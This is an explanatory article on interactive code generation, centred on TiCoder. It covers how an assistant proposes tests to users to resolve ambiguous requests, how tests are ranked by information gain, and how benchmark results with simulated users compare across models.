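# Proposing tests to users as a way to clarify what code should do

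## What it means to ask by proposing a test

A coding assistant is software, today usually built on a large language model, that writes programs from requests in ordinary language. These requests often leave out some of the behaviour the user wants (the hidden intent), so the assistant has to guess at it or ask. It can ask a free-form question, which is a clarifying question written and answered in prose. Or it can show the user a concrete test, made up of an input to the future function and the output it should give, and ask whether the pair is right.

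TiCoder (Test-driven Interactive Coder) is an early system of the second kind for language models. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, and *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) developed it further and tried it with programmers.

### One request, several programs

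Both papers start with the same request from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks for entry-level programmers. The request is for a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". Lahiri and colleagues point out that this wording does not specify how many sequences there should be, or whether they must make up the whole string or can be just part of it.

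Each way of filling the gaps gives a different program. In Python, these programs differ only in one line, a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching strings. In the patterns below, `[a-z]+` matches one or more lowercase letters, and `^` and `$` match the start and end of the string.

| Reading of the request | Pattern | `"aa_bb"` | `"aa_bb_cc"` | `"Aaab_abbbc"` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
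| Exactly two sequences, nothing else | `^[a-z]+_[a-z]+$` | True | False | False |
| Two or more sequences, nothing else | `^[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+$` | True | True | False |
| Such sequences anywhere in the string | `[a-z]+_[a-z]+` | True | True | True |

All three programs look reasonable, and a user in a hurry might accept any of them. TiCoder first asks:

`text_lowercase_underscore("aa_bb_cc") == True?`

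The user in the example wants exactly two sequences and answers no, which eliminates the second and third programs without anyone having to read code. A yes would have eliminated only the first program, and the assistant would have needed another question, perhaps about `"Aaab_abbbc"`, to choose between the other two. In the papers, the assistant next asks whether `"aa_bb"` should return True. The user says yes, which eliminates no programs because all three pass that test, but the user now has an approved test that can catch mistakes in later edits.

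A free-form question on the same point might be "Should there be exactly two groups of lowercase letters, or may there be more?", to which the user replies "only two". This is about as easy to answer, and the reply conveys more in one respect, because it states a rule that also covers `"aa_bb_cc_dd"`. A rejected test fixes the behaviour on one input and relies on the available programs to generalise from it. However, a computer can check a rejected test against every program without interpreting anything, whereas a language model has to interpret "only two", which leaves some cases unclear, such as whether it rules out `"Xaa_bb"`.

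### The vocabulary of tests and scores

The simplest unit test calls one function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. For example, the Python line `assert text_lowercase_underscore("aa_bb") == True` stops with an error if the comparison fails. A proposed test is one that the assistant shows the user as a question, with the assistant's guess as the expected output. The guess about `"aa_bb_cc"` was wrong, but the question was still useful.

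The three programs in the table are candidate programs, which are the model's attempts at one request. A distinguishing input is an input on which two candidates give different outputs. For the first two programs, `"aa_bb_cc"` is a distinguishing input and `"aa_bb"` is not.

Some inputs have no right output. A function that computes real square roots, for example, is defined only for numbers that are not negative. Such a requirement on the input is called a precondition. The test `SqRoot(-4) == -2` violates this precondition, so a user asked whether the test is correct could not sensibly answer yes or no.

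To measure whether questions help, researchers need to know what the user wanted, and they use benchmarks as a stand-in for that. Each task in the MBPP benchmark comes with a correct program, called the reference solution, and a set of tests. The TiCoder experiments hide both from the assistant, and the final program counts as correct if it passes all of these hidden tests. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the model passes. For a system that asks questions and then ranks its candidate programs, Fakhoury and colleagues report pass@1@m, the share of tasks on which the top-ranked program passes the hidden tests after m questions.

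Large experiments rarely have people available to answer questions, so they use a simulated user, a program or language model that replies in a person's place. When the question is a test, a program runs the reference solution on the proposed input and compares its output with the proposed output. If the reference solution crashes, the answer is "undefined". Fakhoury and colleagues call this an idealised user, since a real one might struggle to confirm the value of the 100th prime number, for example. Free-form questions can't be answered this way, so a language model usually plays the user and is given the fuller description or the reference solution.

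### What the user has to do

The underscore function is too simple to show every form of answer, because it returns only True or False, so rejecting one value also supplies the other. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) has a better example. The user wants to reformat phone numbers so that `"555.988.0139"` becomes `"(555) 988.0139"`, with the second dot left in place.

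| Form of answer | Question to the user | Work for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, reject or undefined | Should the result be `"(555) 988-0139"`? | Judge one finished pair |
| Output | What should the result be? | Work out the result and type it exactly |
| Choice among outputs | `"(555) 988-0139"`, `"(555) 988.0139"` or neither? | Compare the options and pick one |
| Choice among described behaviours | Turn every separator into a hyphen, or keep those after the area code? | Understand each rule and foresee its effects |
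| Prose | How should the function treat numbers with dots? | Decide what matters and put it into words |

Approving or rejecting a test takes the least effort from the user, but a rejection also gives the least information. When the user rejects the hyphen, the correct output is still unknown. The tests can also check a condition instead of a specific output, such as that a stack returns the element last put on it, or that a sorting function's output is a rearrangement of its input. A user can approve such a test at a glance but would have trouble writing it. The third answer, "undefined", removes no candidates. It applies to tests that violate a precondition, and Lahiri and colleagues also use it for tests with syntax errors and tests whose result changes from run to run, such as one that expects today to be Sunday.

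When users answer a proposed test by giving the expected output, the model only has to find a good input, and the users work out the correct output themselves. Fakhoury and colleagues built two versions of TiCoder. In TiCoder-PassFail, users approve or reject each test, while in TiCoder-Output, users who reject a test can also supply the right output.

When the assistant offers a choice among outputs, it shows where its candidates disagree, and the user picks one. The options may all be wrong, so the user needs a way to reject them all. The data-extraction tool in Mayer, Soares and colleagues' *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* offers the user two passages to highlight "or nothing", and it treats "nothing" as a rejection of both.

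The same tool also lets users choose among programs that it paraphrases in English. This shows users the general rule, which can be hard to judge. One correct program in Mayer and colleagues' demonstration reads "extract everything between first whitespace and first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase", and they concede that its logic is far from obvious even to a programmer.

A reply in prose gives the user the most freedom. Unlike an approve/reject answer, it lets the user mention something that no candidate reflects, such as a country code that the function should drop.

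### Ancestry in programming by example

The idea is older than language models. In programming by example, the user supplies a few input-output pairs and the system searches for a program that reproduces them, usually in a small special-purpose language. The best-known product is FlashFill, added to Excel by Microsoft in 2013, which learns to reformat a column from a few cells the user has filled in. A few examples are rarely enough to determine what the user means. Mayer and colleagues note that as many as 10^30 programs can fit them, and a wrong one may look fine on every row the user happens to check. They quote John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks and who praised the concept but warned that it could produce "lots of bad data".

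In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010), the system picks the next example itself. It looks for two programs that fit the examples so far and an input on which their outputs differ. An oracle, meaning any source of correct outputs, then gives the output for that input, which rules out at least one of the two programs. The search relies on an SMT solver, a tool that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. The method covers programs without loops, such as short routines that manipulate bits.

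Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, generalised this into a dialogue between a learner that sends queries and an oracle that responds. The oracle is typically an automatic procedure and "sometimes even a human user", and they assume it always responds correctly. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) defines two queries that correspond to answer forms above. A membership query, which corresponds to approve/reject, returns true exactly when the specification permits a given input-output pair. An input-output query, which corresponds to the output answer, returns the correct output for a given input.

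People are worse oracles than solvers, and the next systems were designed with that in mind. In 2015, Mayer and colleagues drew the distinguishing inputs from the user's own document, so a user extracting authors from a bibliography had to say whether one of them was "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". Le and colleagues added a component called the hypothesizer, which compares the remaining candidates and turns their disagreements into yes/no or multiple-choice questions. They argued that a user who faces thousands of candidate programs, often without a full specification in mind, will struggle to think of the example that exposes the wrong ones, whereas the system can compute where the candidates disagree.

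*Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that lets users annotate examples. Someone who wants a pattern for phone numbers with an optional plus sign can mark the plus as literal and the digits after it as standing for digits in general. The user can also mark parts of a generated program as desired or undesired. These annotations tell the system why an example is right, which it would have to infer if the user only approved the example.

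### What language models changed

These systems depended on small languages and on search procedures or solvers that could compute distinguishing inputs. Python is not a small language, and it has no comparable tools for computing these inputs. Fakhoury and colleagues call generating them automatically by symbolic methods "inconceivable" for general-purpose languages like Python. Language models made a cruder method practical. The model writes a batch of candidate programs and a batch of tests from the same request, and the assistant runs every test on every program. Any test that some candidates pass and others fail contains a distinguishing input. The user can start with a one-sentence request and doesn't have to think up any examples.

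The cruder method of sampling tests can't guarantee that the remaining programs are equivalent, because the tests can all miss an input on which the programs differ. A solver can guarantee this by proving that no such input exists. TiCoder also only selects among programs the model has already written, so if none of them matches the user's hidden intent, no answer from the user will produce one that does.

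Generated tests cannot replace the user either. CodeT, an earlier method that Fakhoury and colleagues discuss, also has a model write both programs and tests, but it favours those that agree with many of the others and doesn't ask anyone what the code should do. If most of the model's candidate programs for the underscore task allowed three sequences and its tests did too, that agreement would count in favour of the wrong reading.

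The case for asking a test question instead of a free-form one depends on two separate comparisons: how much of the hidden intent each form uncovers, and how well each suits training in which a model is rewarded only when its final program passes the hidden tests. The underscore task shows that a question can uncover intent without helping the model earn that reward. In the three benchmark tests that Lahiri and colleagues print for this task, `"aab_cbbbc"` should return True, while `"aab_Abbbc"` and `"Aaab_abbbc"` should return False. None of these strings has more than one underscore, so the program that accepts two or more sequences passes all three tests, although it contradicts the reference solution on `"aa_bb_cc"`. A model rewarded on those tests alone would gain nothing by asking about the point on which the two programs differ.

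## Theory: how the test is chosen and what an answer can tell

For a single request, TiCoder works with up to a hundred candidate programs and dozens of possible tests, but a user may be willing to answer only a few questions. The choice of tests to show therefore strongly affects how much of the user's hidden intent the method uncovers.

### TiCoder step by step

Lahiri and colleagues present the procedure as an algorithm with interchangeable parts. With their default parts, it runs like this:

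1. Sample 100 candidate programs from the model, with the function's name, parameters and description as the prompt.
2. Sample 50 tests with the same prompt. The function has no body yet, so the prompt has Python's placeholder `pass` in its place, followed by the start of a test for the model to complete.
3. Trim and extend the tests. Drop any part that is not valid Python and anything after the first assertion. Then run each test's input through each candidate program and add a new test for every output that appears.
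4. Run every test on every program and record which programs pass, fail or crash.
5. Rank the tests by how evenly they split the programs, and show the user the top one.
6. Prune the programs. After a yes, remove every program that does not return the proposed output. After a no, remove every program that does return it. After "undefined", remove nothing.
7. Re-rank the remaining programs by how many of the remaining tests each one passes.
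8. Go back to step 5, unless the user has reached the limit on questions or no tests remain. At that point, return the approved tests and the ranked programs.

The extra tests in step 3 help when the model proposes a revealing input but gives the wrong output for it. If at least one candidate program is correct, running it on that input produces the right output, so the pool then contains a test that the user can approve. This helps most when the function returns strings or lists, because the model has many ways to guess those wrong.

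Running a hundred programs on fifty tests each takes 5,000 runs before the first question, not counting runs for the tests added in step 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that this much computing could be a problem for complex code.

Pruning can remove a program that passes the hidden tests, although Lahiri and colleagues state that it never does. In the underscore task, the user's no to `"aa_bb_cc"` removes the program that accepts two or more sequences, even though that program passes the hidden tests. Pruning never removes a program that agrees with the reference solution on every input, provided the user answers correctly.

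### The ranking score

To rank a test t, TiCoder counts the programs that pass it and the programs that fail it, and divides the smaller number by the larger:

s(t) = min(passing, failing) / max(passing, failing)

A test scores 1 if half of the programs pass it and half fail, and 0 if they all pass or all fail. An even split is attractive because the user's answer will remove about half of the programs whether it is yes or no. Lahiri and colleagues justify the score by assuming that each program is equally likely to be correct or incorrect.

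Both TiCoder papers work through three programs and three tests for the underscore task. One program wrongly allows a capital letter at the start, another wrongly allows more than two sequences, and the last is correct.

| Test | Allows a capital | Allows more sequences | Correct program | s(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | pass | fail | fail | 1/2 |
| t2: `"aa_bb_cc"` should return True | pass | pass | fail | 1/2 |
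| t3 | pass | pass | pass | 0/3 = 0 |

The user would approve t3 and reject the other two. TiCoder will not propose t3 first, since no program fails it. It ranks t1 and t2 equally, although rejecting t2 removes both wrong programs and rejecting t1 removes only the one that allows a capital.

The difference affects which program the user sees first. Before any question, the correct program ranks last because it passes only one of the three tests, while the program that allows a capital passes all three. If the user answers no to t2, only the correct program remains. If the user answers no to t1 and the pool has no other tests, the program that allows more sequences ranks first, because it passes both remaining tests and the correct program passes only one.

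A ranking that always chose t2 here would have to know which programs are correct. Lahiri and colleagues compute such an ideal ranking only as an upper limit for comparison. They also try showing the user randomly chosen tests, which lowers the share of MBPP tasks solved after five questions from 85.94% to 71.89%. The simple score therefore helps, even though it ignores which answer is more likely.

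### When the answer is "undefined"

A program that crashes on a test counts as neither passing nor failing, because the input probably violates a precondition, in which case the user would answer "undefined".

Fakhoury and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. One MBPP task asks for a function called `zero_count`, whose reference solution fails with a division by zero if the list is empty. TiCoder's highest-ranked test for it is:

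`zero_count([]) == 0`

Of the 80 distinct candidate programs, 8 pass this test, 11 fail it and 61 crash. Its score of 8/11, or about 0.73, is the highest of any test. But the function is undefined for an empty list, so the user answers "undefined" and TiCoder removes nothing. It can't safely remove any program, because a correct one may behave in any way on an input that the user never intends to give it.

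The score here describes only 19 of the 80 programs. The other 61 crash, which fairly strongly suggests that the question is a bad one. If the share of programs that crash is a rough estimate of the chance that the user's intended function is undefined too, this question has about a three in four chance of achieving nothing. The split of 8 to 11 would be misleading even if the user answered yes or no. A program that crashes does not return the proposed output, so a yes would remove 72 programs, while a no would remove only 8.

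The programming-by-example system in *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) handles crashes differently. It picks a row of the user's data and asks for the right output. When programs fail on a row, the system counts each failure as a different output, which makes the row look very informative. The paper gives the example of two programs, one that extracts the first digit of a string and one that extracts the second. Both fail on `"ABC"`, but it would be "a stretch" to conclude that they behave alike. Counting failures as different outputs makes sense when the inputs come from the user's own data, since the user has to do something with every row, but TiCoder's inputs come from a model, and many of them may never occur in practice.

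Checking inputs in advance avoids undefined ones. *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a baseline that runs the target program on the inputs it ranks highest and discards those that crash it. The baseline needs between 2.5 and 5.7 checks per question on average, and in one case it needed 357. These checks take little time when a program supplies the answers, but with a human user each one would be another question.

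### Measuring a question in bits

Information theory provides a common unit for comparing different kinds of questions. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about something that has several possible values. If the values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For N equally likely programs, the entropy is log₂ N bits, so 16 programs have 4 bits of entropy, and every halving of the set removes one bit. The information gain from an answer is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The assistant must choose a question before it has the answer, so it uses the expected information gain, which is the average gain over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

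Computing it looks laborious, because it seems to require the entropy of the remaining programs after every possible answer. Tiwari and colleagues use a standard identity, the chain rule, to avoid this. The joint uncertainty about the program and the answer is the same whichever we learn first:

H(program) + H(answer, given the program) = H(answer) + H(program, given the answer)

Once we know which program the user wants, we also know its output on any input, so the second term on the left is zero. Rearranging gives

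H(program) − H(program, given the answer) = H(answer)

The left side is the expected information gain, which equals the entropy of the answer, so the most informative question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. The assistant can estimate this entropy for an input by running all candidate programs on it and counting how often each output appears.

TiCoder's score is a simplified version of the same rule. For a yes/no question on which no program crashes, both s(t) and the entropy rise as the split becomes more even, so they rank tests in the same order. The 1-to-2 split in the underscore example has a score of 1/2 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. An even split has a score of 1 and an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no answer.

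*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) applies expected information gain to language models. The system samples a set of solutions and five candidate questions, works out how each solution would answer each question, and asks the question with the highest expected gain. The paper shows that if all solutions are equally likely, the best question with a given number of possible answers divides the solutions into groups of equal size. A question with n possible answers can convey up to log₂ n bits, so questions with more possible answers can convey more. At the extreme, the assistant could list every candidate program and ask which one is right. This would take only one question, but the user would have to read all the programs. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore prefer questions with few possible answers and an even split.

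### Looking further than one question ahead

Picking the question with the highest expected gain each time is a greedy strategy, because it ignores which questions will come later. A full plan would be a tree with a question at each branching point and a branch for each answer. The best plan is the tree that needs the fewest questions in the worst case. Tiwari and colleagues show that finding this tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for large problems, so they use the greedy strategy instead. The greedy strategy is also the best one on some problems, such as finding where a new number belongs in a sorted list. The first question is about the middle of the list and the next is about the middle of the remaining half, which is binary search.

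Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the greedy strategy can take more questions than necessary. An assistant must identify one of eight equally likely programs using four yes/no questions, each of which splits the programs 4 to 4. Each question therefore gives 1 bit of information, and the greedy strategy might start with any of them. Three of the questions together identify every program, so an assistant that starts with one of those can finish in exactly 3 questions. If it starts with the fourth, every follow-up question splits the four remaining programs 1 to 3, and it needs 3.25 questions on average and 4 in the worst case. The loss is small here. Huang and colleagues avoid it by training a neural network to choose inputs that are informative as a series.

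The minimax strategy in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) prepares for the worst answer instead of the average one. It chooses the question whose least helpful answer leaves the surviving programs with the lowest total probability. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidate programs, which check whether x is greater than 0, greater than 1, and so on up to 999. The best question is what the program should return for x = 500, because either answer eliminates half of them. If "greater than 0" instead has a probability of 0.5005 and the other 999 programs share the rest equally, it is better to ask about x = 1, where only "greater than 0" returns True.

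For yes/no questions, minimax and expected information gain both select the most even split, but they can disagree when more answers are possible. Suppose one input divides ten equally likely programs into two groups of 5, and another divides them into one group of 6 and four groups of 1. The second input gives more information on average (1.77 bits, compared with 1 bit), so expected information gain selects it. Minimax selects the first because it leaves at most 5 programs, while the second may leave 6.

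However well the assistant chooses its questions, m yes/no questions have at most 2^m possible sequences of answers, so telling N programs apart in every case requires at least log₂ N questions. That is 4 questions for 16 programs and 7 for 100. Tiwari and colleagues mention that up to 10²⁰ programs in a typical language for data transformation can fit a single example. Separating that many would take at least 67 yes/no questions.

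The limit is less severe in practice because many of TiCoder's 100 programs behave identically, and the assistant only has to distinguish different behaviours. If some programs are much more likely than others, the average number of questions can also be lower than log₂ N, since the limit on the average is the entropy. Systems with enormous program spaces use this by ranking plausible programs first. They also work from samples, because they can't run every program on every input. Ji and colleagues give one algorithm that uses samples to approximate a known strategy quickly enough for live use, and another that asks fewer questions but allows a bounded rate of errors.

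The assistant also has to decide when to stop asking questions. In theory, it should stop when it can predict the answer to every remaining question, but this can take a long time. Tiwari and colleagues tried several versions of their system on 791 text-transformation tasks. One version considered almost every row of data. It stopped with a wrong program only 3 times, but it solved only 41 tasks within two questions and asked 5,082 unnecessary questions across all tasks, about rows that its current program already handled correctly. Another version grouped rows by what the outputs looked like and considered only a few from each group. It solved 611 tasks within two questions and asked 276 unnecessary questions, but it stopped with a wrong program 193 times. They consider stopping too early the worse mistake, because the user then has to find the error, whereas an unnecessary question only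 requires the user to confirm an output.

TiCoder avoids the problem by setting a fixed limit on the number of questions. The older system by Le and colleagues asks a question only if its expected benefit score exceeds a threshold.

### Approving an output or supplying it

The same arithmetic shows how much information an assistant loses by asking the user to approve an output instead of asking what the output should be. Suppose there are 16 equally likely programs, and on some input they return four different outputs, each produced by four of the programs.

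If the assistant proposes one of these outputs, the user says yes with a probability of 1/4, which leaves 4 programs, and no with a probability of 3/4, which leaves 12. The expected information gain is

(1/4) × log₂ 4 + (3/4) × log₂ (4/3) = 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits

If the assistant asks the user for the output instead, every possible answer leaves 4 programs, so the gain is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. To learn as much through approval, the assistant would have to propose outputs one at a time, which takes one question with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/4, and three otherwise, or 2.25 on average. Asking for the output should therefore yield more information per question whenever a function has many possible outputs and the user never makes a mistake.

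The hybrid in TiCoder-Output is just as informative in this example. A yes leaves 4 programs, and so does a no followed by the right output, but the user has to work out an output only three times in four. However, Fakhoury and colleagues use the same ranking score in both versions of TiCoder, and this score does not account for the information in a corrected output. Suppose the 16 programs return eight different outputs on some input, with two programs for each output. Proposing one of these outputs splits the programs 2 to 14, which scores only 0.14. An input that splits them 8 to 8 scores 1, so TiCoder would ask about it first. If the user can supply outputs, however, the low-scoring input gives 3 bits of information and the high-scoring one gives only 1.

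The advantage of output answers disappears for functions that return only True or False, such as the underscore function. It also shrinks if users make more mistakes producing an output than judging one. In the 16-program example, an output answer would still give more information than a flawless yes or no until about 24% of the outputs were wrong. This assumes that the wrong outputs are spread evenly over the other three possibilities, and that the assistant uses the known error rate to lower the probability of programs that conflict with the answer instead of removing them. TiCoder removes them, so it would tolerate fewer mistakes.

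### A prose answer on the same terms

A free-form question also divides the candidate programs into groups, one for each possible reply. A yes-or-no question, such as whether there may be more than two sequences, yields at most 1 bit, the same as a proposed test. A more open question can yield more. Suppose the 16 programs for the underscore task result from four independent choices: whether to allow capitals, digits, extra sequences, and other text around the match. The reply "exactly two groups of lowercase letters and nothing else" settles all four choices and so yields 4 bits. A test of this function can never yield more than 1 bit, even if the user supplies the output. Free-form questions are therefore most useful for exactly those functions where asking the user for the output has no advantage over proposing it.

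A rule can also reduce the number of questions. A strange program that forbids three sequences but allows four is consistent with the user's no to `"aa_bb_cc"`, so the assistant would need another test to exclude it. The words "exactly two" exclude it without that test.

The drawback is that a model, not a Python interpreter, has to check the programs against the rule, and any misjudgement has the same effect as a wrong answer from the user. The assistant also relies on the model's judgement before it asks anything, because computing the expected gain of a prose question requires predicting which answer fits each program.

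Kobalczyk and colleagues tried both kinds of checking. For questions in prose, they used a version of Twenty Questions in which a model had ten questions to identify an animal. At each turn, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and judged what the answer to each of five possible questions would be for each animal. Choosing the question by expected gain worked better than asking the model for a good one, by a clear margin with GPT-3.5-turbo and a much smaller one with the stronger GPT-4o-mini. Both models are old, so the margin might be even smaller today. The model's judgements were unreliable. As answers accumulated, it listed more animals that contradicted them, and the researchers had to add two rounds of checks to remove these animals. In the code experiments, where the questions were tests, a Python interpreter did the checking almost without error.

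Expected information gain also doesn't measure the benefit of using prose to bring up something that no candidate reflects, such as the country code in the phone number task. A question about it has an expected gain of zero, because the candidates don't disagree, even if the reply would show that they are all wrong.

### What pruning takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that the right program is among the candidates. Fakhoury and colleagues found at least one correct program among 100 samples from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on 89.75% of MBPP tasks. For the much smaller CodeGen-6B, the figure was only 43.55% on HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks.

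When no candidate is right, it is more useful for the user to supply the expected output than only to reject a proposed one. If no candidate returns the expected output, the assistant has no programs left and must write new ones. After a rejection, wrong programs that return other outputs survive, and there is no sign that they are wrong. Kobalczyk and colleagues make their method less dependent on the first batch by sampling new programs after every answer, with the answered tests added to the prompt, and keeping only programs that pass those tests.

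The candidates must also differ on the point at issue, and some test in the pool has to expose the difference. If all the programs share a misreading, every test about it scores 0, even though it may be the most useful question to ask. A lopsided split causes a milder form of the same problem. If 15 of 16 programs allow three sequences and one does not, a test of this point has a score of 1/15 and an expected gain of 0.34 bits, so it will rank low. But the 15 programs may agree only because the model tends to produce similar code, which is weak evidence of what this user wants. If the two readings are equally likely, the test's expected gain is 1 bit.

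The calculations so far have mostly treated all candidate programs as equally likely, and it is not obvious what would be better. Kobalczyk and colleagues tried using the probabilities that the model assigns to its solutions. In the animal game, this did significantly worse than treating all the animals as equally likely. They conclude that the model's probabilities are a poor guide to what a given user has in mind. They also found that asking for a "diverse" set of animals gave a better spread, especially when the sample was small.

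Finally, the user's answers have to be correct. After a wrong answer, TiCoder removes every program that behaves correctly on that input, and later answers cannot restore them. If users answered one question in ten wrongly, and the mistakes were independent, the right program would survive five questions only 59% of the time. A method could instead treat programs that conflict with an answer as less likely without removing them, so that later answers could make them more likely again. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a test when they are unsure.

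## Benchmark runs with a simulated user who never errs

Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder on 591 short Python tasks with seven language models and allowed up to five questions per task. That comes to about 20,000 questions for each form of answer, too many for a group of volunteers to answer, so they took the answers from the benchmark's reference solution. The earlier TiCoder experiments and most later work used the same method.

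### The reference solution as the user

In these experiments, the user's intent is defined as whatever the reference solution does. Kobalczyk and colleagues list several HumanEval requests they consider ambiguous. One is for a function that counts "boredoms", meaning sentences that start with the word "I", but it does not specify whether "I'm tired" is one. Whatever the reference solution returns for that sentence is treated as the intent, even if the solution's author never thought about the case.

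This kind of simulated user therefore gives a definite answer for every input that doesn't crash the program, whereas a person might not care or might not have decided yet. Its answers also agree with the hidden tests, because the reference solution passes them.

Many HumanEval requests include a few example inputs and outputs, which Lahiri and colleagues deleted. Otherwise TiCoder could have proposed the examples as tests, with approval guaranteed. Fakhoury and colleagues also deleted them. The requests in both studies are therefore vaguer than the original ones, which leaves more room for questions.

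### Codex in 2022

Lahiri and colleagues used code-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's Codex family, to write 100 programs for each task. On average, a program picked at random from the 100 passes the hidden tests on 48.24% of MBPP tasks. TiCoder's top-ranked program passes on 70.73% after one approve/reject answer and 85.95% after five. On HumanEval, the share rises from 30.49% for a random pick to 55.28% after one answer and 84.47% after five.

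A random pick is a weak starting point, though. The researchers sampled the programs at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied but each program less reliable. When they set the temperature to zero and requested one program, code-davinci-002 solved 61.59% of MBPP tasks. CodeT, which ranks programs without asking the user anything, solved 63.70%. TiCoder scored 7 points higher than CodeT on MBPP after one answer from the user, and 22 points higher after five. On HumanEval, CodeT solved 58.54%. TiCoder was 3 points behind it after one answer and overtook it after the second.

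The first answer helps even less if the assistant doesn't choose the question carefully. Lahiri and colleagues also tried a version that shows the user the model's tests in the order they come and does not rank the programs. With that version, accuracy after one answer is only 52.69% on MBPP and 37.80% on HumanEval, well below what CodeT achieves without a user.

Two further versions show where TiCoder loses accuracy. One uses the ideal ranking to pick the best question from TiCoder's own pool of tests. The other uses the benchmark's hidden tests as questions instead.

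| After one answer | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| TiCoder | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| Best question from TiCoder's pool | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Hidden tests as questions | 87.4% | 90.9% |

On MBPP, nearly all of the shortfall comes from the choice of question, because the pool usually contains a test almost as useful as a hidden one. On HumanEval, the pool itself seems to be the larger problem, as even the best choice from it falls 21 points short of the hidden tests. This comparison is a little unfair, though, because a hidden HumanEval test usually combines several checks, so one question covers several inputs.

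The user also gets to keep the approved tests. The simulated user approved the first proposed test on 61.12% of MBPP tasks and 73.17% of HumanEval tasks. Within ten questions, it had approved at least one test on 87.12% of MBPP tasks and 95.73% of HumanEval tasks.

### Seven models in 2024

Fakhoury and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models and added output answers. The table shows six of their fourteen combinations of model and benchmark. CodeGen-6B and CodeGen2.5-7B are small open models from Salesforce, with 6 and 7 billion parameters.

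| Benchmark and model | pass@1, no questions | pass@100 | One approve/reject answer | Five approve/reject answers | Five output answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, code-davinci-002 | 48.25 | 89.75 | 68.42 | 81.97 | 87.71 |
| MBPP, GPT-4-32k | 67.13 | 87.35 | 81.56 | 83.70 | 85.79 |
| HumanEval, code-davinci-002 | 30.49 | 91.49 | 51.66 | 74.37 | 84.50 |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-6B | 11.41 | 43.55 | 15.32 | 29.56 | 48.12 |
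| HumanEval, CodeGen2.5-7B | 21.39 | 76.21 | 32.82 | 52.33 | 68.25 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4-32k | 60.72 | 89.02 | 76.10 | 79.49 | 82.54 |

The pass@100 column gives the share of tasks with at least one correct program among the 100. TiCoder cannot exceed this share because it writes no new programs after an answer. GPT-4-32k, for example, wrote no correct program for 18 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, so TiCoder could not have solved those with any number of answers. On another 6.5% of tasks, GPT-4-32k did write a correct program, but TiCoder had not ranked one first after five output answers.

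The CodeGen-6B row breaks this rule, with a score of 48.12% on HumanEval after five output answers and a ceiling of 43.55%. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same programs and tasks. The ceiling is more suspicious because it does not correspond to a whole number of tasks (71 out of 164 would be 43.29%, and 72 would be 43.90%). It may be a misprint or come from a different set of tasks.

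The oldest model, code-davinci-002, does surprisingly well. Without questions, it is far less accurate than GPT-4-32k, but it has the highest ceiling of all seven models on both benchmarks and the highest score on both after five output answers. Its programs vary more, which makes a random pick less likely to be correct but gives the user more alternatives to choose from by answering questions. A newer model can be more reliable and still benefit less from questions, because its 100 programs contain fewer alternatives.

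The stronger models also get most of their benefit from the first question. For GPT-4-32k on HumanEval, one approve/reject answer provides 15.4 of the 18.8 points gained after five answers. For CodeGen-6B, it provides only 3.9 of 18.2.

### Checking the headline claims

The abstract by Fakhoury and colleagues gives an average gain of 45.97 points within five questions, across both benchmarks and all models. The body of the paper gives 45.73 points and attributes this gain to output answers. Neither number follows from the published results. The simple average over all fourteen combinations of model and benchmark is 33.5 points for five output answers and 26.3 for five approve/reject answers, and only four combinations gain more than 45 points with either kind of answer.

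The abstract mentions four models and the results cover seven, so the abstract's average may date from before the researchers added the three chat models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4-32k). This doesn't fully explain the figure, because the other four models gain 43.9 points on average with output answers. The chat models gain 19.6 points with output answers and 17.4 with approve/reject answers, both less than half of the abstract's average. These two gains are probably the most relevant figures for anyone using a modern model.

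Fakhoury and colleagues also claim that approve/reject answers always stay "within 9%" of output answers. This is true for the chat models, where the two differ by at most 3.1 points after five questions, but false for five of the fourteen combinations of model and benchmark. The gap is 10.1 points for code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, and it ranges from 10.8 to 18.6 points (29.56% versus 48.12% in the table) for the two CodeGen models. The average gap is 7.2 points, so the claim would have been fair if it had been about averages.

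The small models probably need output answers more because they write fewer correct programs and guess more wrong outputs, so a rejection more often leaves other wrong programs in place.

After one approve/reject answer, code-davinci-002 scores 68.42% on MBPP. This is higher than GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-32k score without asking the user any questions, but lower than GPT-4-turbo's 69.80%, so a third claim, that it beats all three chat models, is wrong. The comparison also uses the best of 100 programs from code-davinci-002 but only one program from each chat model.

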